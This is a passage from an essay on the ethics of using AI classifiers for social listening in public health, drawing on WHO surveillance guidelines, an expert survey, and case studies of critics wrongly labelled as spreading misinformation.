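WHO's older guidelines on disease surveillance are firmer about protecting individuals. Under Guideline 17, which The Communication Initiative reproduces, health agencies should not share identifiable data with bodies likely to use it against the people concerned. The guidelines also require continuous monitoring for harm, according to WHO's *Annex 4. Ethical considerations in public health surveillance*. The rule on sharing data applies easily to a list of accounts that a model has flagged, although the guidelines were not written with chatbots in mind. The simplest way for an agency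 to follow the rule is not to keep such a list.

In *Responsible artificial intelligence in public health*, Mahl, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) asked experts what they expected from AI in emergency communication. The University of Zurich and WHO's European office ran the study in two rounds between May and July 2024. In the first, 54 researchers and practitioners from 27 countries answered open questions. In the second, 34 of them ranked the answers. Social listening was among the top three opportunities for 32% of the experts, second to producing and distributing content (44%). Bias in the algorithms and threats to privacy ranked highest among the risks.

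The experts also rated seven possible futures for the next five years. They rated a loss of public trust because of AI as the most important to address (4.74 out of 5) and as fairly likely (3.94). Each expert could choose only three of 18 actions as the most important. Half chose regulation, 44% chose continuous monitoring of the systems and 26% chose keeping a person in the process. Given the three-choice limit, experts who didn't choose human review may still have supported it.

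The panel's opinions are informed, but they predate the current models, and nearly half of the panel (46%) rated their own knowledge of AI as basic. The opinions are better evidence of what worries people in public health than of how often a classifier fails.

### Surveillance and the labelling of critics

*Social Listening and its Issues* (Doan, 2025) criticizes WHO's version of social listening, arguing that it includes steering people as well as hearing them. Doan points to an earlier report on vaccine demand that acknowledges "legitimate concerns" about vaccines but concentrates on nudging hesitant people and correcting misinformation. An agency with that attitude will treat every objection as a problem with the public and may never consider that the objection is right.

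Two of Doan's cases show that better accuracy would not solve this, because a correct label can still lead to a harmful response. In one, at the start of the COVID-19 outbreak, the Chinese doctor Li Wenliang told about 100 medical colleagues in a private chat that seven cases of SARS had been confirmed, and the authorities punished him. The disease was not SARS, so a strict fact-checker could have correctly labelled the message false, even though it was a valuable warning.

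In the second case, from early 2020, Vietnamese authorities wrongly announced that WHO had approved a test kit made by the company Việt Á. People could check this online, but other users attacked those who questioned the announcement and mass-reported them to Facebook. The error became widely known almost two years later, through a bribery investigation. A classifier that treated official statements as correct would have labelled the critics as the source of misinformation.

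Neither case involved a language model, and Doan describes the dangers as possible rather than inevitable. Governments punished critics long before they had classifiers, but a classifier makes critics easier to find because it can search millions of posts for a particular opinion. Even a system designed with good intentions can end up being used this way. The LISTEN team found journalists and health professionals among the most influential accounts in its data, and recommends monitoring highly visible accounts. That could help an agency find people who can spread accurate information, but a government that wanted to suppress criticism could use it to watch journalists. The Japanese team's practice of analysing posts only in aggregate, without identifying or quoting anyone, is a safer default.

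Waiting can also do harm. WHO's European office argues, in ReliefWeb's *Responsible AI use can advance risk communication and infodemic management in emergencies*, that AI can help to find harmful stories before they affect people's decisions. In Japan, vaccination fell sharply and was slow to recover. After reports of adverse reactions to the HPV vaccine, the health ministry stopped actively recommending it in 2013. Coverage fell from as high as 70% to less than 1%, according to *Influence of LINE-Assisted Provision of Information about Human Papillomavirus*, and the ministry did not resume its recommendation until 2022. *Understanding Human Papillomavirus Vaccination Hesitancy in Japan Using Social Media* reports that uptake remained low afterwards.

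But it isn't clear that faster labelling would have prevented this. The ministry already knew about the reports, and its own decision caused much of the damage. Japan needed a quick investigation and a clear account of the results. Labelling the first families' stories as misinformation before anyone had investigated them would have been unjustified and might have made the distrust worse.

Doan proposes applying the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act before they are certain of a risk if the measures are proportionate, temporary and reviewed. For a health agency, this would mean acting fast where a mistake is easy to correct. If posts about chest pain after a new vaccine start to multiply, the agency could respond the same day without calling any post false. It could announce that it is checking the reports, tell people which symptoms need urgent care, and say when it will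 publish an update.
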